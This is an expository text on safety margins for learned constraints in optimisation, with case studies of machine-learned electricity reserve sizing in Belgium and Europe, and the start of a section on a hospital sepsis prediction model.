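
### Exact coverage with any selected risk

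In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues construct an example in which a correctly calibrated margin gives no protection. A decision is a point (u, v) in the unit square, so u and v both lie between 0 and 1. The true limit is

u + v − 1 ≤ 0

which permits the triangle below the diagonal. The learned limit is v − 1 ≤ 0. It ignores u, so its error at any point is exactly u. If the developer draws calibration points evenly from the square, the errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the conformal margin for 90% reliability is about 0.9. Coverage is exact: with 99 calibration points, the margin covers the error at a new random point with a probability of 90%.

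With a margin of 0.9, the learned limit becomes v ≤ 0.1. The optimiser then minimises βu − v, where β is a price that differs from problem to problem. The term −v always rewards a larger v, so the optimiser sets v to 0.1. Its choice of u depends on the sign of β:

- If β is positive, it sets u to 0. The true limit gives 0 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so the decision is safe.
- If β is negative, it sets u to 1. The true limit gives 1 + 0.1 − 1 = 0.1, so the decision breaks the limit.

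The selected risk therefore equals the share of problems with a negative β, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Only 0.5% of random points satisfy the learned limit with its margin but violate the true limit, yet the optimiser picks a point in that small region whenever β is negative.

A stricter reliability level makes the violations smaller but no less frequent. At 99%, the margin is about 0.99 and the optimiser sets v to 0.01, so a bad decision exceeds the limit by 0.01 instead of 0.1.

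Thind and colleagues show that the selected risk is the same whether the learned limit is always too lenient, as it is here, or errs equally in both directions, as v − 0.5 does. The example still relies on a model that ignores one of the two variables that determine the limit. It proves that coverage alone does not bound the selected risk, but a developer cannot use it to estimate how high the risk usually is.

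### Why reweighting cannot repair the margin

One could reweight the calibration points by likelihood ratios, since the optimiser's decisions have a different distribution. Fannjiang and colleagues did this for problems in which a model's own predictions determine the next input. Like the weighting for covariate shift, their method needs the old and new data to overlap.

There is no such overlap when the learned limit binds, which means the optimiser's decision lies exactly on the limit. In the square, every returned decision lies on the line v = 0.1. A random calibration point has zero probability of falling on that line, so the likelihood ratio would require dividing by zero. Thind and colleagues prove that the same happens in general, for almost every calibration set, if the errors have a continuous distribution. The limit only has to bind in some of the problems. In their certification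 experiments, it bound for 64% of the returned decisions on one benchmark and 70% on another.

A developer might try to solve this by giving extra weight to calibration points close to the line. That would not help in the square. The errors of those points are also spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the margin would again be about 0.9. The extra weight accounts for the optimiser's decisions being on the line, but not for where along it they lie.

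### A reactor, a chemical plant and a water network

Thind and colleagues tested conformal margins on three simulated systems. The first is a methane reactor that must produce a minimum flow of benzene. The second is the Williams–Otto plant, a standard model in chemical engineering, which must deliver a minimum product flow. In both, the optimiser sets five variables, such as temperature and feed rates. The third is the water network of Hanoi, where the optimiser chooses the diameters of eight groups of pipes and the pressure must stay high enough at every junction. A simulator supplies the true flows and pressures.

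They trained models of the three limits, calibrated a margin for 90% reliability, and had the optimiser solve 200 problems with different objectives. They repeated this five times for each system.

| System | Random inputs covered by the margin | Decisions breaking the limit, no margin | Decisions breaking the limit, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 89–94% | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto plant | 90–92% | 36.6% | 35.2% |
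| Hanoi water network | 90–92% | 50.7% | 48.5% |

In 6 of the 15 runs, the margin led to slightly more violations than no margin. The difference between the last two columns is small partly because the researchers had trained the models to overestimate the limit function at most training points. This overestimation already acted as a margin, so the conformal step added little, and in two runs the margin it added was slightly negative. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that margins have no effect, but much stronger evidence that a third to a half of the decisions an optimiser returns can break the limit even when the model and margin together cover 90% of random inputs.

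The objectives came in equal numbers from five families, two of which deliberately steered the optimiser towards inputs where the model had been too lenient. Ordinary objectives might therefore cause fewer violations, but in a separate study on the reactor and the plant, coverage still fell when the objectives had random weights. The margins covered at least 89.5% of random inputs in all 30 runs, but less than 90% of the returned decisions in 26 of them, and only 17% in the worst. When the learned limit binds, every decision that the margin does not cover is a violation.

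To find the cause, the researchers also drew random points that were as close to the learned limit as the returned decisions. In almost every comparable run, the margin's coverage was 12 to 70 percentage points higher for these random points than for the returned decisions. They then added a penalty that pulled the optimiser towards a safe point away from the limit. With the strongest penalty, coverage of the returned decisions reached 100% in 28 of the 30 runs. Both results point to the optimiser's search as the cause, rather than a model that is poor everywhere near the limit.

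Thind and colleagues also tried smaller values of α on the methane reactor with two kinds of model, a formula found by an automated search and a small neural network. The table shows the lowest and highest coverage over five repetitions.

| Violation probability α | Formula, random inputs | Formula, returned decisions | Neural network, random inputs | Neural network, returned decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
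| 10% | 91% | 53–71% | 96–99% | 19–60% |
| 5% | 96% | 58–78% | 96–100% | 46–74% |
| 2% | 97% | 63–80% | 99–100% | 46–84% |
| 1% | 99% | 100% | 99–100% | 76–96% |

At 1%, the formula's margin finally covered all the returned decisions, but their objective values were 20–26% worse than at 10%. The neural network's margin was still too small. Both models' margins covered almost the same share of random inputs at that level, so a developer looking only at calibration data could not have told which margin was adequate.

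Errors in a learned limit can make a planner too cautious instead of causing violations. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) compared several kinds of error over five random seeds, in a small simulation of a planner that has to avoid an obstacle and stay inside a workspace. The planner became too cautious when it used noisy or poorly trained estimates of its distance from the limits. When it had exact distances but a model of its own motion with an 80% error in speed, it broke both limits repeatedly. A developer who checks only the learned limit would miss violations caused by errors in the motion model.

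### An assumption about the optimiser

*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, by Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues, presents C-MICL, a method that builds a conformal margin into the optimisation. The developer trains one model to predict the constrained quantity and a second to predict the size of the first model's error. The margin at each decision is a calibrated multiple of that predicted error, and the optimiser may choose a decision only if the whole interval around the prediction lies within the limits.

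Ovalle and colleagues prove that such a decision is truly safe with probability at least 1 − α. The proof assumes that, among truly safe decisions and among unsafe ones, whether the optimiser accepts a decision is independent of whether its interval covers the true value. They explain this assumption for safe decisions, but it is very strong for unsafe ones. If an accepted decision is unsafe, its interval lies inside the limits and the true value lies outside, so the interval cannot cover it. Acceptance and coverage can then be independent only if the optimiser never accepts an unsafe decision, which is close to what the theorem is meant to establish.

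Ovalle and colleagues report that C-MICL consistently reached its target in their experiments, which included the methane reactor. Thind and colleagues got mixed results on the same reactor. With the formula as the model and C-MICL's kind of margin, coverage of the returned decisions was at least 94% in four of five repetitions and 80% in the fifth. With the neural network, it was below 90% in all five. Whether the assumption is good enough therefore seems to depend on the model, and the developer can find out only by checking returned decisions against the true limit.

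### Certifying the returned decisions

Thind and colleagues propose a five-step method, selected-risk calibration, that calibrates directly on the decisions the optimiser chooses. Each unit of calibration is a whole problem together with the decision the optimiser returns for it, rather than a random input. If past and future problems come from the same source, their outcomes are comparable even though the optimiser chose every decision.

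1. The developer lists several shapes of margin, from a constant one to one proportional to the model's predicted error, and scales each until it costs the same on a set of trial problems. The cost is how much worse the objective becomes.
2. The optimiser solves another set of problems with each shape. The developer checks the decisions against the true limit, picks the shape with the fewest violations, and fixes that margin.
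3. The optimiser solves 300 fresh problems with the fixed margin.
4. The developer counts the decisions that break the true limit. A problem for which the optimiser finds no permitted decision also counts as a violation.
5. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound on the selected risk. If the bound is no higher than the target, the margin is certified.

The researchers set the target at 12% and wanted 95% confidence that no certificate in the study was wrong. Because they tested 40 margins, they allowed each one an error probability of 0.05/40, or 0.125%. To be certified, a margin may therefore have at most 19 violations in 300 problems, or 6.3%. A developer who tested only one margin could allow 26 violations.

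The method certified 28 of the 40 margins. The researchers then tested 30 of the 40 margins on 200 new problems each. The 22 certified margins in this group had violation rates of at most 5%, and the 8 rejected ones had rates between 13% and 20%. When the researchers repeated the certification on another 300 problems, 39 of the 40 verdicts were the same. The margin whose verdict changed had 18 violations the first time and 28 the second.

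The main difficulty is checking the true limit. One certified margin took 1,800 checks, 1,500 to compare five shapes on 300 problems and 300 for the certificate. That is easy with a fast simulator, but much harder if each check is a physical experiment. The target is also modest. Even with no violations in 300 problems, the study's rule could not certify a selected risk below 2.2%.

Dumouchelle and colleagues also search for a decision and test its safety separately. Their benchmarks involve no learned model, but they show that an optimiser can exploit a sample of scenarios much as it can exploit a model. The usual method, sample average approximation, requires the decision to stay within the limits in a given share of the sampled scenarios, of which there were 1,000 here. When the required reliability was 99%, the method achieved it on 45% of the small knapsack problems (choosing the most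 valuable items that fit within several capacities) and on none of the medium or large ones.

Dumouchelle and colleagues' certified method, which used a million fresh scenarios, met the required reliability level on every instance, and its average objective was within 0.64% of the best known in every setting. Margins based on a normal curve and an equal split of the violation probability also met that level on every instance, but they worsened the objective by 1.6% to 7.5%. Fresh scenarios therefore allowed much smaller margins at the same reliability level. The researchers could generate a million of them because they knew the distribution, but the developer of a learned limit usually doesn't know it.

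### Comparing margins at equal cost

A large enough margin can always prevent violations, so Thind and colleagues also compared methods that give up the same amount of objective value. For their own method they used a more elaborate correction, which adds a smooth function fitted to the errors that remain after the conformal margin, using both random inputs and decisions the optimiser had returned. The table shows the share of decisions that broke the limit when every method gave up as much objective value as C-MICL does at its published setting.

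| Method | Methane reactor | Williams–Otto plant | Hanoi water network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction fitted to returned decisions | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| C-MICL | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| C-MICL, retrained on the same extra points | 12% | 23% | 43% |
| Agreement among five models | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| Larger constant margin | 26% | 20% | 22% |
| Conformal margin with a smaller α | 29% | 20% | 8% |
| Limits on each variable, from the training data | 28% | 26% | 20% |

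Across all three systems and three cost levels, the fitted correction had no more violations than the alternative in 57 of 62 comparisons. Only part of this advantage comes from its 2,100 additional data points, whose true limit values had to be checked. When C-MICL's error model had the same points, C-MICL's violations fell from 33% to 12% on the methane reactor but hardly changed on the Hanoi network.

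The Hanoi model was also far more accurate than the other two, explaining more than 99% of the variance in its training data compared with 76–90%. Simpler margins did at least as well on Hanoi. One method trained five models on different samples of the data and required the decision to be acceptable under most of them. Ovalle and colleagues note that this method has no formal guarantee and that each added model enlarges the optimisation problem.

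No method made decisions much safer at a low cost. With the fitted correction at a quarter of C-MICL's cost, 42% of decisions on the reactor still broke the limit. Thind and colleagues ran this comparison without the certification step, which would have rejected such a margin.

### Calibrating a whole set of decisions

In Directed Inclusion Safety Calibration (DISC), Bao and colleagues instead calibrate a set of decisions so that, with the required probability, every decision in it is safe. The optimiser can then choose any decision in the set, under any objective, without raising the risk.

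Suppose each review centre can take the clinic's cases as long as it receives no more than 1,100 from elsewhere. The clinic keeps a centre on its list if the forecast of cases from elsewhere plus a margin is at most 1,100. On one past day, centre A had a forecast of 700 and received 900, while centre B had a forecast of 1,050 and received 1,120. A method based on coverage would need a margin of 200 for that day to cover the error at A, even though A stayed well below the limit. Only B was overloaded, and any margin above 50 would have removed it from the list.

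DISC therefore records 50 for that day. For every past day, it records the smallest margin that would have left only safe centres on the list, then applies the conformal ranking rule to these margins. If the days are exchangeable and there are no ties, 999 past days and a 99% target give a probability between 99% and 99.1% that the whole list is safe. Bao and colleagues prove that, for the two kinds of set they study, the DISC set contains every decision that the corresponding older method would allow. In their experiments on several types of decision problem, DISC also reached the target with larger sets.

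The guarantee depends on two conditions that the clinic might meet and the methane reactor does not. The first is that the constraint function is known, so the developer can tell from a recorded outcome whether any decision would have been safe. The clinic can check this for all ten centres if it has their loads and capacities. The reactor's constraint function is unknown, so a record of one operating point does not show what would have happened at another.

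The second condition is that the decision does not affect the outcome. If other clinics avoid a centre once this clinic has booked it, the past loads no longer show what would have happened under a different choice. Certifying the decisions the optimiser returns does not require this condition, as long as the test decisions take effect as they would in use.

DISC can also take a lot of computation, since each score requires a search for the worst decision in a whole set. When an exact search is impractical, the developer can use an upper bound on the score, which keeps the guarantee but shrinks the set. The set may even be empty, which is safe by definition but leaves the optimiser with no decision to choose.

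### Training the model to avoid unsafe decisions

A developer can train the predictor to account for the optimiser instead of adding a margin afterwards. Mandi and colleagues do this with two penalties. During training, the optimiser solves each problem using the predicted values. If the resulting decision breaks the true limits, the first penalty pushes the predictions towards values that would have ruled it out. Used alone, this penalty could make the predicted limits so strict that no useful decision remains. The second penalty therefore applies when the predictions would rule out the truly best decision. A weight between 0 and 1 balances the two penalties, and higher values favour safety.

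They tested the method on two knapsack problems, one with unknown item weights and one with unknown capacities, and on a factory that buys ore from ten suppliers without knowing its exact copper and zinc content. Ordinary training for accuracy led to infeasible decisions in 33%, 60% and 53% of cases, respectively. With a weight of 0.8, these shares fell to 6%, 4% and 18%, but the feasible decisions became worse. Their average loss compared with the best possible decision rose from 6% to 13%, from 17% to 43%, and from 17% to 49%.

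When the item weights were unknown, raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.5 cut infeasible decisions from 57% to 13%, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 made almost no difference. The weight is therefore not a reliability level, since a developer can't use it to predict how often decisions will be infeasible. There is also no proof that these rates will hold for new problems. A developer could still use the method to build a better model and then certify the decisions, a combination that Thind and colleagues explicitly allow for.

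### Keeping decisions near the data

Another option is to forbid decisions unlike anything in the training data. Researchers call the permitted area a trust region. A common choice is the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents that contains every data point.

Öztekin and colleagues use many small trust regions instead of one large one. At each step, their method fits a simple model to data near the current decision, moves to the best decision within the hull of those data, and repeats. It stops if no local model is accurate enough. In their example with a curved limit, the first three steps used 66, 30 and 30 data points, and straight-line models were enough. The true limit function was 0.141, 0.032 and 0.020 at the three decisions. These values fell quickly but stayed above zero, so each decision still broke the limit slightly, and the method would also need a margin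 to be safe.

Trust regions guard against extrapolation, but a model can be too lenient for other reasons. Calibration and training points fill the unit square, so the hull of a large sample excludes almost nothing and the optimiser can still get very close to the bad corner. Hulls can also be expensive. On the reactor and the plant, even the loosest hull that Thind and colleagues tried cost more than C-MICL at its published setting. Their correction had fewer violations than the hull in 24 of 30 comparisons, at the same or lower cost. The hull was significantly better in three, all from one run on the reactor in which the correction cost less than half as much.

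### When the objectives change

The choice between these methods depends largely on what the developer can check. DISC suits problems where past records show which decisions would have been safe, and it needs no further tests. If the developer can only learn whether a decision is safe by trying or simulating it, they have to test the decisions the optimiser returns. Penalties and trust regions can reduce violations in both situations, but the developer still has to measure the remaining violation rate.

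Unlike ordinary calibration, a certificate for returned decisions also depends on the mix of objectives. Thind and colleagues show that if the mix changes, the selected risk can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new mixes. A certified 12% could become 22% after a change of 10 percentage points. A new price list might cause such a change, even if the plant, the model and the margin stay the same. In the unit square, if the share of problems with a negative β rose from 5% to 50%, the selected risk would also rise from 5% to 50%, while coverage of random points would remain exactly 90%. DISC avoids this weakness because its guarantee holds for every objective at once.

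## Operating records: electricity reserves sized with machine learning

Since 2020, Belgium's grid operator, Elia, has used machine learning to decide how much electricity reserve to hold for the next day. This reserve is a safety margin made up of power stations, storage and large consumers that stand ready to change their output or consumption when Elia asks. EU law sets a minimum reliability level, and the national regulator approves the method. Unlike the simulated plants in the previous section, this is a real grid, and meters record how much reserve it needed in each quarter of an hour.

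### What the reserve must cover

Electricity supply and demand must match at every moment. Producers, suppliers and traders must each balance their own position, and the grid operator deals with the remaining difference, called the imbalance. An imbalance arises when wind, sunshine or demand departs from the forecast, or when a power station or cable fails. A large imbalance pulls the grid's frequency away from its normal value and in extreme cases can cause blackouts.

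One type of reserve, which many countries hold jointly, halts the change in frequency within seconds. Each operator then removes the imbalance with its own frequency restoration reserve, part of which responds automatically and part of which staff call on manually. Article 157 of the EU's System Operation Guideline, a regulation from 2017, governs the size of this restoration reserve. The Dutch energy regulator reprints the article in a recent decision, ACM's *Besluit van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt van 22 januari 2026* (2026). The main requirements are:

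- Upward reserve must cover shortages at least 99% of the time, judged on at least one full year of recent records.
- Downward reserve must cover surpluses at least 99% of the time on the same records.
- Neither reserve may be smaller than the largest imbalance that a single failure could cause, such as the loss of the biggest power station or cable.

A year has 35,040 quarter-hours, so the 99% rule lets each reserve fall short in 350 of them, or about 88 hours. Lawmakers wrote this level into the regulation, whereas structural engineers can derive theirs from the costs of safety and failure.

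### Sizing the reserve once a year

Until 2019 Elia calculated its upward reserve once a year. *Dynamic dimensioning approach for operating reserves*, by De Vos, Stevens and colleagues, describes the procedure.

1. Elia took past imbalances and removed the effect of plant failures.
2. It scaled up the wind and solar forecast errors to match the capacity it expected in the following year, and allowed for market participants becoming better at balancing.
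3. It simulated failures of all generating units larger than 100 megawatts (MW).
4. It combined the two distributions by convolution, which gives the distribution of the sum of two independent quantities.
5. It set the reserve at the 99.9% quantile, the value that the combined shortage stays below 99.9% of the time, or at the largest single failure if that was greater.

For 2018 this gave 1,190 MW, in a country whose demand peaks at about 13,000 MW.

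A simplified grid shows why the last step needs both parts. Suppose the grid has five plants of 1,000 MW, each plant fails twice a year, and each failure causes an imbalance for eight hours. A plant is then missing 0.9% of the time. Suppose also that ordinary forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200 MW. The operator needs about 1,250 MW to cover the combined shortage 99.9% of the time, but only about 610 MW to cover it 99% of the time, because plants are missing less than 1% of the time. An operator with 610 MW would meet the 99% requirement and still run short almost every time a plant failed. The fixed minimum of 1,000 MW rules out such a small reserve and, in this example, raises reliability to about 99.5%.

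The yearly calculation depended heavily on guesses about the year ahead, including how much market participants would reduce their imbalances. De Vos and colleagues estimate from past data that these reductions averaged 4.5% a year. If that continued, the yearly method would require 1,417 MW of upward reserve for 2020. It would require 1,564 MW with no further improvement and 1,364 MW with reductions of 7% a year, a difference of 200 MW. A single yearly figure also has to cover the windiest days, so it is larger than necessary on calm ones.

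### Learning the risk of each day

De Vos and colleagues tested whether Elia could size the reserve a day ahead, using forecasts of wind, sun, demand and weather. They compared three learning methods:

- K-means sorts past quarter-hours into groups with similar conditions and gives each group its own distribution of imbalances.
- K-nearest neighbours finds the past quarter-hours that most resemble the one ahead and uses their imbalances.
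- A neural network predicts the required quantile directly.

The researchers then had to use convolution to combine each day's distribution of forecast errors with simulated failures, which were based on plant maintenance schedules and the expected flow through Nemo Link, the cable between Belgium and Britain. The neural network was a poor fit for this step because convolution requires a whole distribution and the network supplied only one quantile. In tests on forecast errors alone, it did no better than the other methods. The researchers consider it more promising for larger systems such as Germany's, where the failure of one plant matters less. They also tried a simpler sizing method that updated only the failure risks each day.

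The methods were trained on data from 2015 and the first half of 2016 and tested on the following twelve months, after the data had been adjusted to conditions expected in 2020. The target was 99.9%.

| Method | Time covered | Average upward reserve | Range of upward reserve | Average downward reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly calculation | 99.93% | 1,417 MW | fixed | 1,251 MW |
| Daily failure risks only | 99.91% | 1,387 MW | 1,364–1,418 MW | 1,237 MW |
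| K-means | 99.90% | 1,365 MW | 1,270–1,616 MW | 1,204 MW |
| K-nearest neighbours | 99.89% | 1,353 MW | 1,208–1,616 MW | 1,205 MW |

The learning methods reduced the average upward reserve by only about 4%. De Vos and colleagues estimated the saving at €2.5–3.0 million a year and the cost of running the system at €0.85–1.1 million a year.

The paper treats the timing of the reserve as equally important. The yearly reserve covered shortages 99.86% of the time in the fifth of the year that k-means rated most risky, and 99.96% in the least risky fifth. Like the clinic that meets its target overall but runs short after public holidays, the yearly method gave less protection when the risk was higher. K-means raised the reserve to 1,457 MW in the risky periods and lowered it to 1,304 MW in the calm ones, which brought coverage to 99.89% and 99.91%.

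This evidence is thin, however. A fifth of a year has 7,008 quarter-hours, so coverage of 99.86% and 99.89% means roughly ten and eight shortfalls. In the periods it classed as high-risk, k-nearest neighbours held 46 MW more than the yearly method but covered shortages equally often, 99.84% of the time. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison without plant failures and at lower targets, where shortfalls are more common. With a 99.0% target, daily sizing had a much larger advantage in risky periods, which is better evidence that the method identifies risky days.

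### Belgium's method in daily use

The method now in operation combines k-means and nearest neighbours. According to Elia's (2024) note on its operating rules, the method completes the following calculation before seven each morning for every quarter-hour of the next day.

1. Software compares the forecast conditions with two years of records. It selects the matching one of 15 k-means groups and the 3,500 most similar quarter-hours, and pools their imbalances. Any quarter-hour in both sets counts twice.
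2. Elia calculates the failure risk of Nemo Link and of every plant larger than 50 MW, assuming that a failure affects the balance for eight hours.
3. It combines the two distributions and reads off the 99.0% quantile, once for shortages and once for surpluses.
4. It raises the result, if necessary, to the largest single failure or to the reserve that would have covered 99.0% of past imbalances.
5. It applies the highest figure in each four-hour block to the whole block.

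Elia refits the model every month. If the data are incomplete, it can fall back on a simpler monthly figure that ignores the forecasts.

The target has dropped from 99.9% to 99.0%, the legal minimum, so the allowed shortfall has risen from about 9 hours a year to 88. The 99.90% in the proof of concept came from a simulation at the stricter target, so it doesn't show how often the reserve has been sufficient since 2020. Elia's note contains some indirect evidence. The Belgian regulator asked for a change that would lower the minimum reserve calculated from past imbalances. Elia expected no practical effect in the short term, because the other two calculations already gave higher figures. The reserve it held was therefore larger than the amount that would have covered 99% of recent imbalances. This comparison uses past imbalances, though, and doesn't count later shortfalls.

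### Daily sizing in the Netherlands

The Dutch operator used to do a full analysis every six months, with a smaller update every two months. In September 2025, it began recalculating the largest possible failure daily. ACM's decision, published on 3 February 2026 and in force since 1 March, extends daily sizing to forecast errors.

The operator must take the highest result of three calculations: the largest single failure, the reserve that would have covered 99% of imbalances in a past year, and a learned prediction for the coming period. The learned prediction can therefore raise the reserve above the other two results but cannot lower it below them. It covers errors in the wind and solar forecasts as well as failures of cables and thermal power plants. If a technical fault prevents the calculation, the operator uses fallback values it has set in advance.

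### Choosing a level for a whole region

Imbalances in neighbouring countries partly cancel out, since one may have a surplus while another has a shortage. On 22 June 2026, the EU's agency for energy regulators (ACER) issued its *Methodology for the regional sizing of reserve capacity*, which adds a yearly check for five regions. A coordination centre adds up the imbalances across each region for every quarter-hour and calculates the reserve that would have covered the total for a given share of the past year. The result must be at least as large as the largest failure the region plans for. If the national reserves add up to less, the centre recommends changes, which operators can decline if they give reasons.

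The required share is 99.5% in the Nordic region, 99.90% in the Baltic, 99.99% in south-eastern and south-western Europe, and 100% in central Europe. The *Explanatory note to the First amendment of the Methodology* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives the reasons for each share. The Nordic operators compared several levels using imbalances from 2023 and 2024.

| Share of time covered | Upward reserve | Downward reserve |
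|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.44 GW (largest failure) | 2.45 GW (largest failure) |
| 99% | 2.44 GW (largest failure) | 2.68 GW |
| 99.5% | 2.47 GW | 2.94 GW |
| 100% | 3.35 GW | 4.38 GW |

The operators concluded that 99% or less would threaten security and that 100% would let a few outliers inflate the reserve. Covering the last 0.5% of the time would take about a third more upward reserve and half more downward reserve. During the consultation, the energy company Enel objected that, without supporting data, the choice of levels "risks appearing arbitrary", and ENTSO-E responded with a fuller analysis. Part of the objection remains, because the operators could see how much reserve each level would require before they chose one. But they published the level and must review it every year.

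The central European figure of 100% means only that the reserve would have covered every imbalance in the past year. If the coming year is statistically like the last one, there is an even chance that it will bring a larger imbalance than any in the past year. The 99.99% level is also less precise than it looks, because only three or four quarter-hours a year exceed it, and they could all fall on the same afternoon.

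### The same grid under eight methods

The margin depends on both the reliability level and which risks the reserve must cover. Colpani's 2026 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, *Electrical Reserve Sizing*, applied eight sizing methods to Belgian data from 2024. She grouped the year's quarter-hours into 51 typical situations and simulated the equivalent of 192 years of minute-by-minute imbalances for each situation. Four methods used these simulated imbalances, and the others used formulas or their own calculations based on the same grid.

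The secondary and tertiary reserve, which corresponds roughly to the restoration reserve, ranged from about 424 MW to over 1,700 MW. Changing conditions during the year explain part of this range, but the methods' yearly averages also differed widely. The Nordic method required an average of 570 MW, the French method 1,013 MW, and the method of the Texas operator ERCOT about 1,410 MW. ERCOT's average is high because its method adds up six separately sized products.

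The French and Nordic methods both used the simulated imbalances. Their results differ mainly because the French method fixes the total at the largest single failure, here a nuclear unit of 1,013 MW, while the Nordic method, as Colpani applied it, takes the total from the distribution of imbalances. This is the gap between 610 and 1,000 MW in the simplified grid above. Colpani treated Belgium as having no connections to its neighbours, so none of these figures is Belgium's actual requirement. The comparison also measures only the size of each reserve, and a larger reserve is not necessarily better.

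### Why a learned margin works here

An electricity grid provides much better feedback than most systems that rely on learned predictions. Elia knows the full imbalance within minutes, whether or not the reserve was large enough. Two years of records contain about 70,000 quarter-hours. Successive quarter-hours resemble each other, so they count as fewer independent observations, but the record is still large enough to estimate a 99% level. Of the 3,500 most similar quarter-hours, 35 lie beyond the 99% point. Only three or four lie beyond the 99.9% point, which would be too few for a dependable margin.

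Monthly refitting keeps the record close to present conditions. When a new wind farm opens, its forecast errors start to enter the data within a few months, so Elia no longer has to predict how the generation fleet and the market will develop over a year. The refit uses the size of every error, whereas adaptive conformal inference uses only whether the limit was broken.

The fixed minimum protects the grid when the model is wrong. If a software fault made the learned quantile far too small, Belgium would still hold enough upward reserve to replace its largest plant, about 1,000 MW. In the simplified grid, that reserve alone would satisfy the 99% rule. The minimum works this well only where one failure is large compared with ordinary forecast errors. In central Europe, the largest failure in the regional calculation is 3.0 GW, but covering 99% of the region's imbalances takes 4.3 to 4.6 GW.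 A model that underestimated forecast errors could therefore leave the region short of reserve even if it held the minimum.

The balance between the two risks also shifts over time. De Vos and colleagues simulated Belgium in 2027 with 400 MW gas plants in place of its nuclear units. The learned upward requirement fell below 1,000 MW in some periods when Belgium was exporting through Nemo Link, because losing an exporting cable causes a surplus rather than a shortage. In the Netherlands, 2 GW connections to planned offshore wind farms could raise the minimum.

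A shortfall is also far less serious than the collapse of a building, which helps explain why a level as low as 99% can be acceptable. The jointly held reserve reacts first. If an imbalance persists, Elia can ask the market for more offers, use offers left over from the normal selection, and start units that are too slow for the ordinary reserve. One trigger is a remaining imbalance above a quarter of the synchronous area's reference incident, roughly 750 MW, for more than 30 minutes. In December 2024, Elia (2024) proposed a further technical measure for use after all of these. Whenever Elia does more than issue a public warning, it must report to the regulator within 15 working days, explaining what happened and what it has learned.

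Elia also planned to test a new daily calculation of the automatic part of the reserve by publishing the results for three months while still buying the amount set by the old method. An AI developer could test a new margin in the same way, by calculating and recording it without letting it affect any decision.

### Where the method is exposed

Solar power is growing so fast that last year's records are a poor guide to the reserves needed. In south-western Europe, a reserve that covered 99% of imbalances in one direction would have been 2.6 GW, but the largest such imbalance was 5.3 GW. ENTSO-E notes that the largest deviations occurred in hours of high solar output, when help from central Europe might not be available. The operators therefore chose to cover 99.99% of imbalances, which gives a larger margin but still relies on data from the same past year. The break in the data was even clearer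 for the Baltic operators, whose grid joined the continental system in February 2025. They decided that earlier records were not fully relevant and limited the calculation to one year.

The data in Belgium's two-year record are on average more than a year old, despite the monthly refits. If the spread of imbalances grows by 10% a year and the forecasts don't reflect that growth, the record understates the current spread by about 10%. With normally distributed errors, a reserve margin meant to be sufficient 99% of the time would then be sufficient about 98.2% of the time, and the hours of shortfall per year would rise from 88 to about 158.

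If the growth comes from new solar panels, higher solar forecasts will make the software select past periods with high output, which reduces the error. This works less well on days with record output, when the fixed minimum matters most. The nearest-neighbours step always selects 3,500 quarter-hours, however different they are from the day ahead, and on such a day nearly all of them come from days with less solar power.

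Elia also removes periods with plant failures from the data, because a separate calculation covers them. It removes unusual events too, such as a breakdown in the trading link between national markets, which that calculation does not cover. These exclusions keep a few odd days from distorting the ordinary margin, but they also remove examples of the conditions most likely to cause a large imbalance. De Vos and colleagues raise a similar concern about rare events such as a solar eclipse.

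Offshore storms are the most striking exclusion. Belgium's offshore wind farms stand close together and tend to shut down together in high winds. De Vos and colleagues expected their combined capacity to reach about 2,200 MW by 2020, more than twice the largest single failure. Elia does not count such a shutdown as a failure, because forecasters can predict the most powerful storms at least a few hours ahead, giving market participants time to buy replacement power. Elia has a separate procedure in case they do not buy enough.

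The reserve therefore depends partly on how market participants behave. So far their reactions seem to have helped, since they pay for their imbalances and have gradually reduced them. Monthly refitting can follow such slow changes, but it could not prevent an overshoot if many companies responded to the same warning within minutes. Prices could create another feedback, because companies would have less reason to avoid imbalances if a larger reserve made them cheaper. De Vos and colleagues say it is unclear how daily changes in the reserve will affect prices. They could not measure this effect in their test because they used imbalances from before Elia introduced the method.

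Market conditions can also affect how reserves are sized. In 2022 the Belgian regulator requested a change to the sizing of the automatic reserve. Elia (2022) described the change as a temporary response to exceptional market conditions and maintained that Belgium still needed a daily method. The requirement remained fixed at 117 MW until October 2024, the date planned for that method. A correct requirement is useful only if the operator can buy the capacity, so Elia (2023) proposed making bids mandatory in the first auction for manual reserve whenever the market is tight.

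## Operating records: medical prediction and driverless vehicles

Belgium's grid operator knows within minutes how much reserve it needed. A hospital may wait weeks to learn whether a prediction was right, and by then its own treatment may have changed the outcome. Operators of driverless cars learn of a crash at once, but fatal crashes are so rare that even tens of millions of miles of driving provide little evidence about them. In both fields, the data also keep changing after release.

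### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Hundreds of US hospitals use a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records. The model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. The threshold acts as a safety margin. Lowering it catches more cases but causes more false alarms, much as a larger margin leaves the clinic with more idle places.

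Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight concerned a patient with sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 5.4% of stays without an alert, compared with 6.6% of all stays, so the absence of an alert gave staff almost no reassurance.

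Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63, well below Epic's own figure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but Epic defined sepsis by billing codes alone, while his team used a clinical definition. The same model can therefore have different violation rates under different definitions of sepsis.

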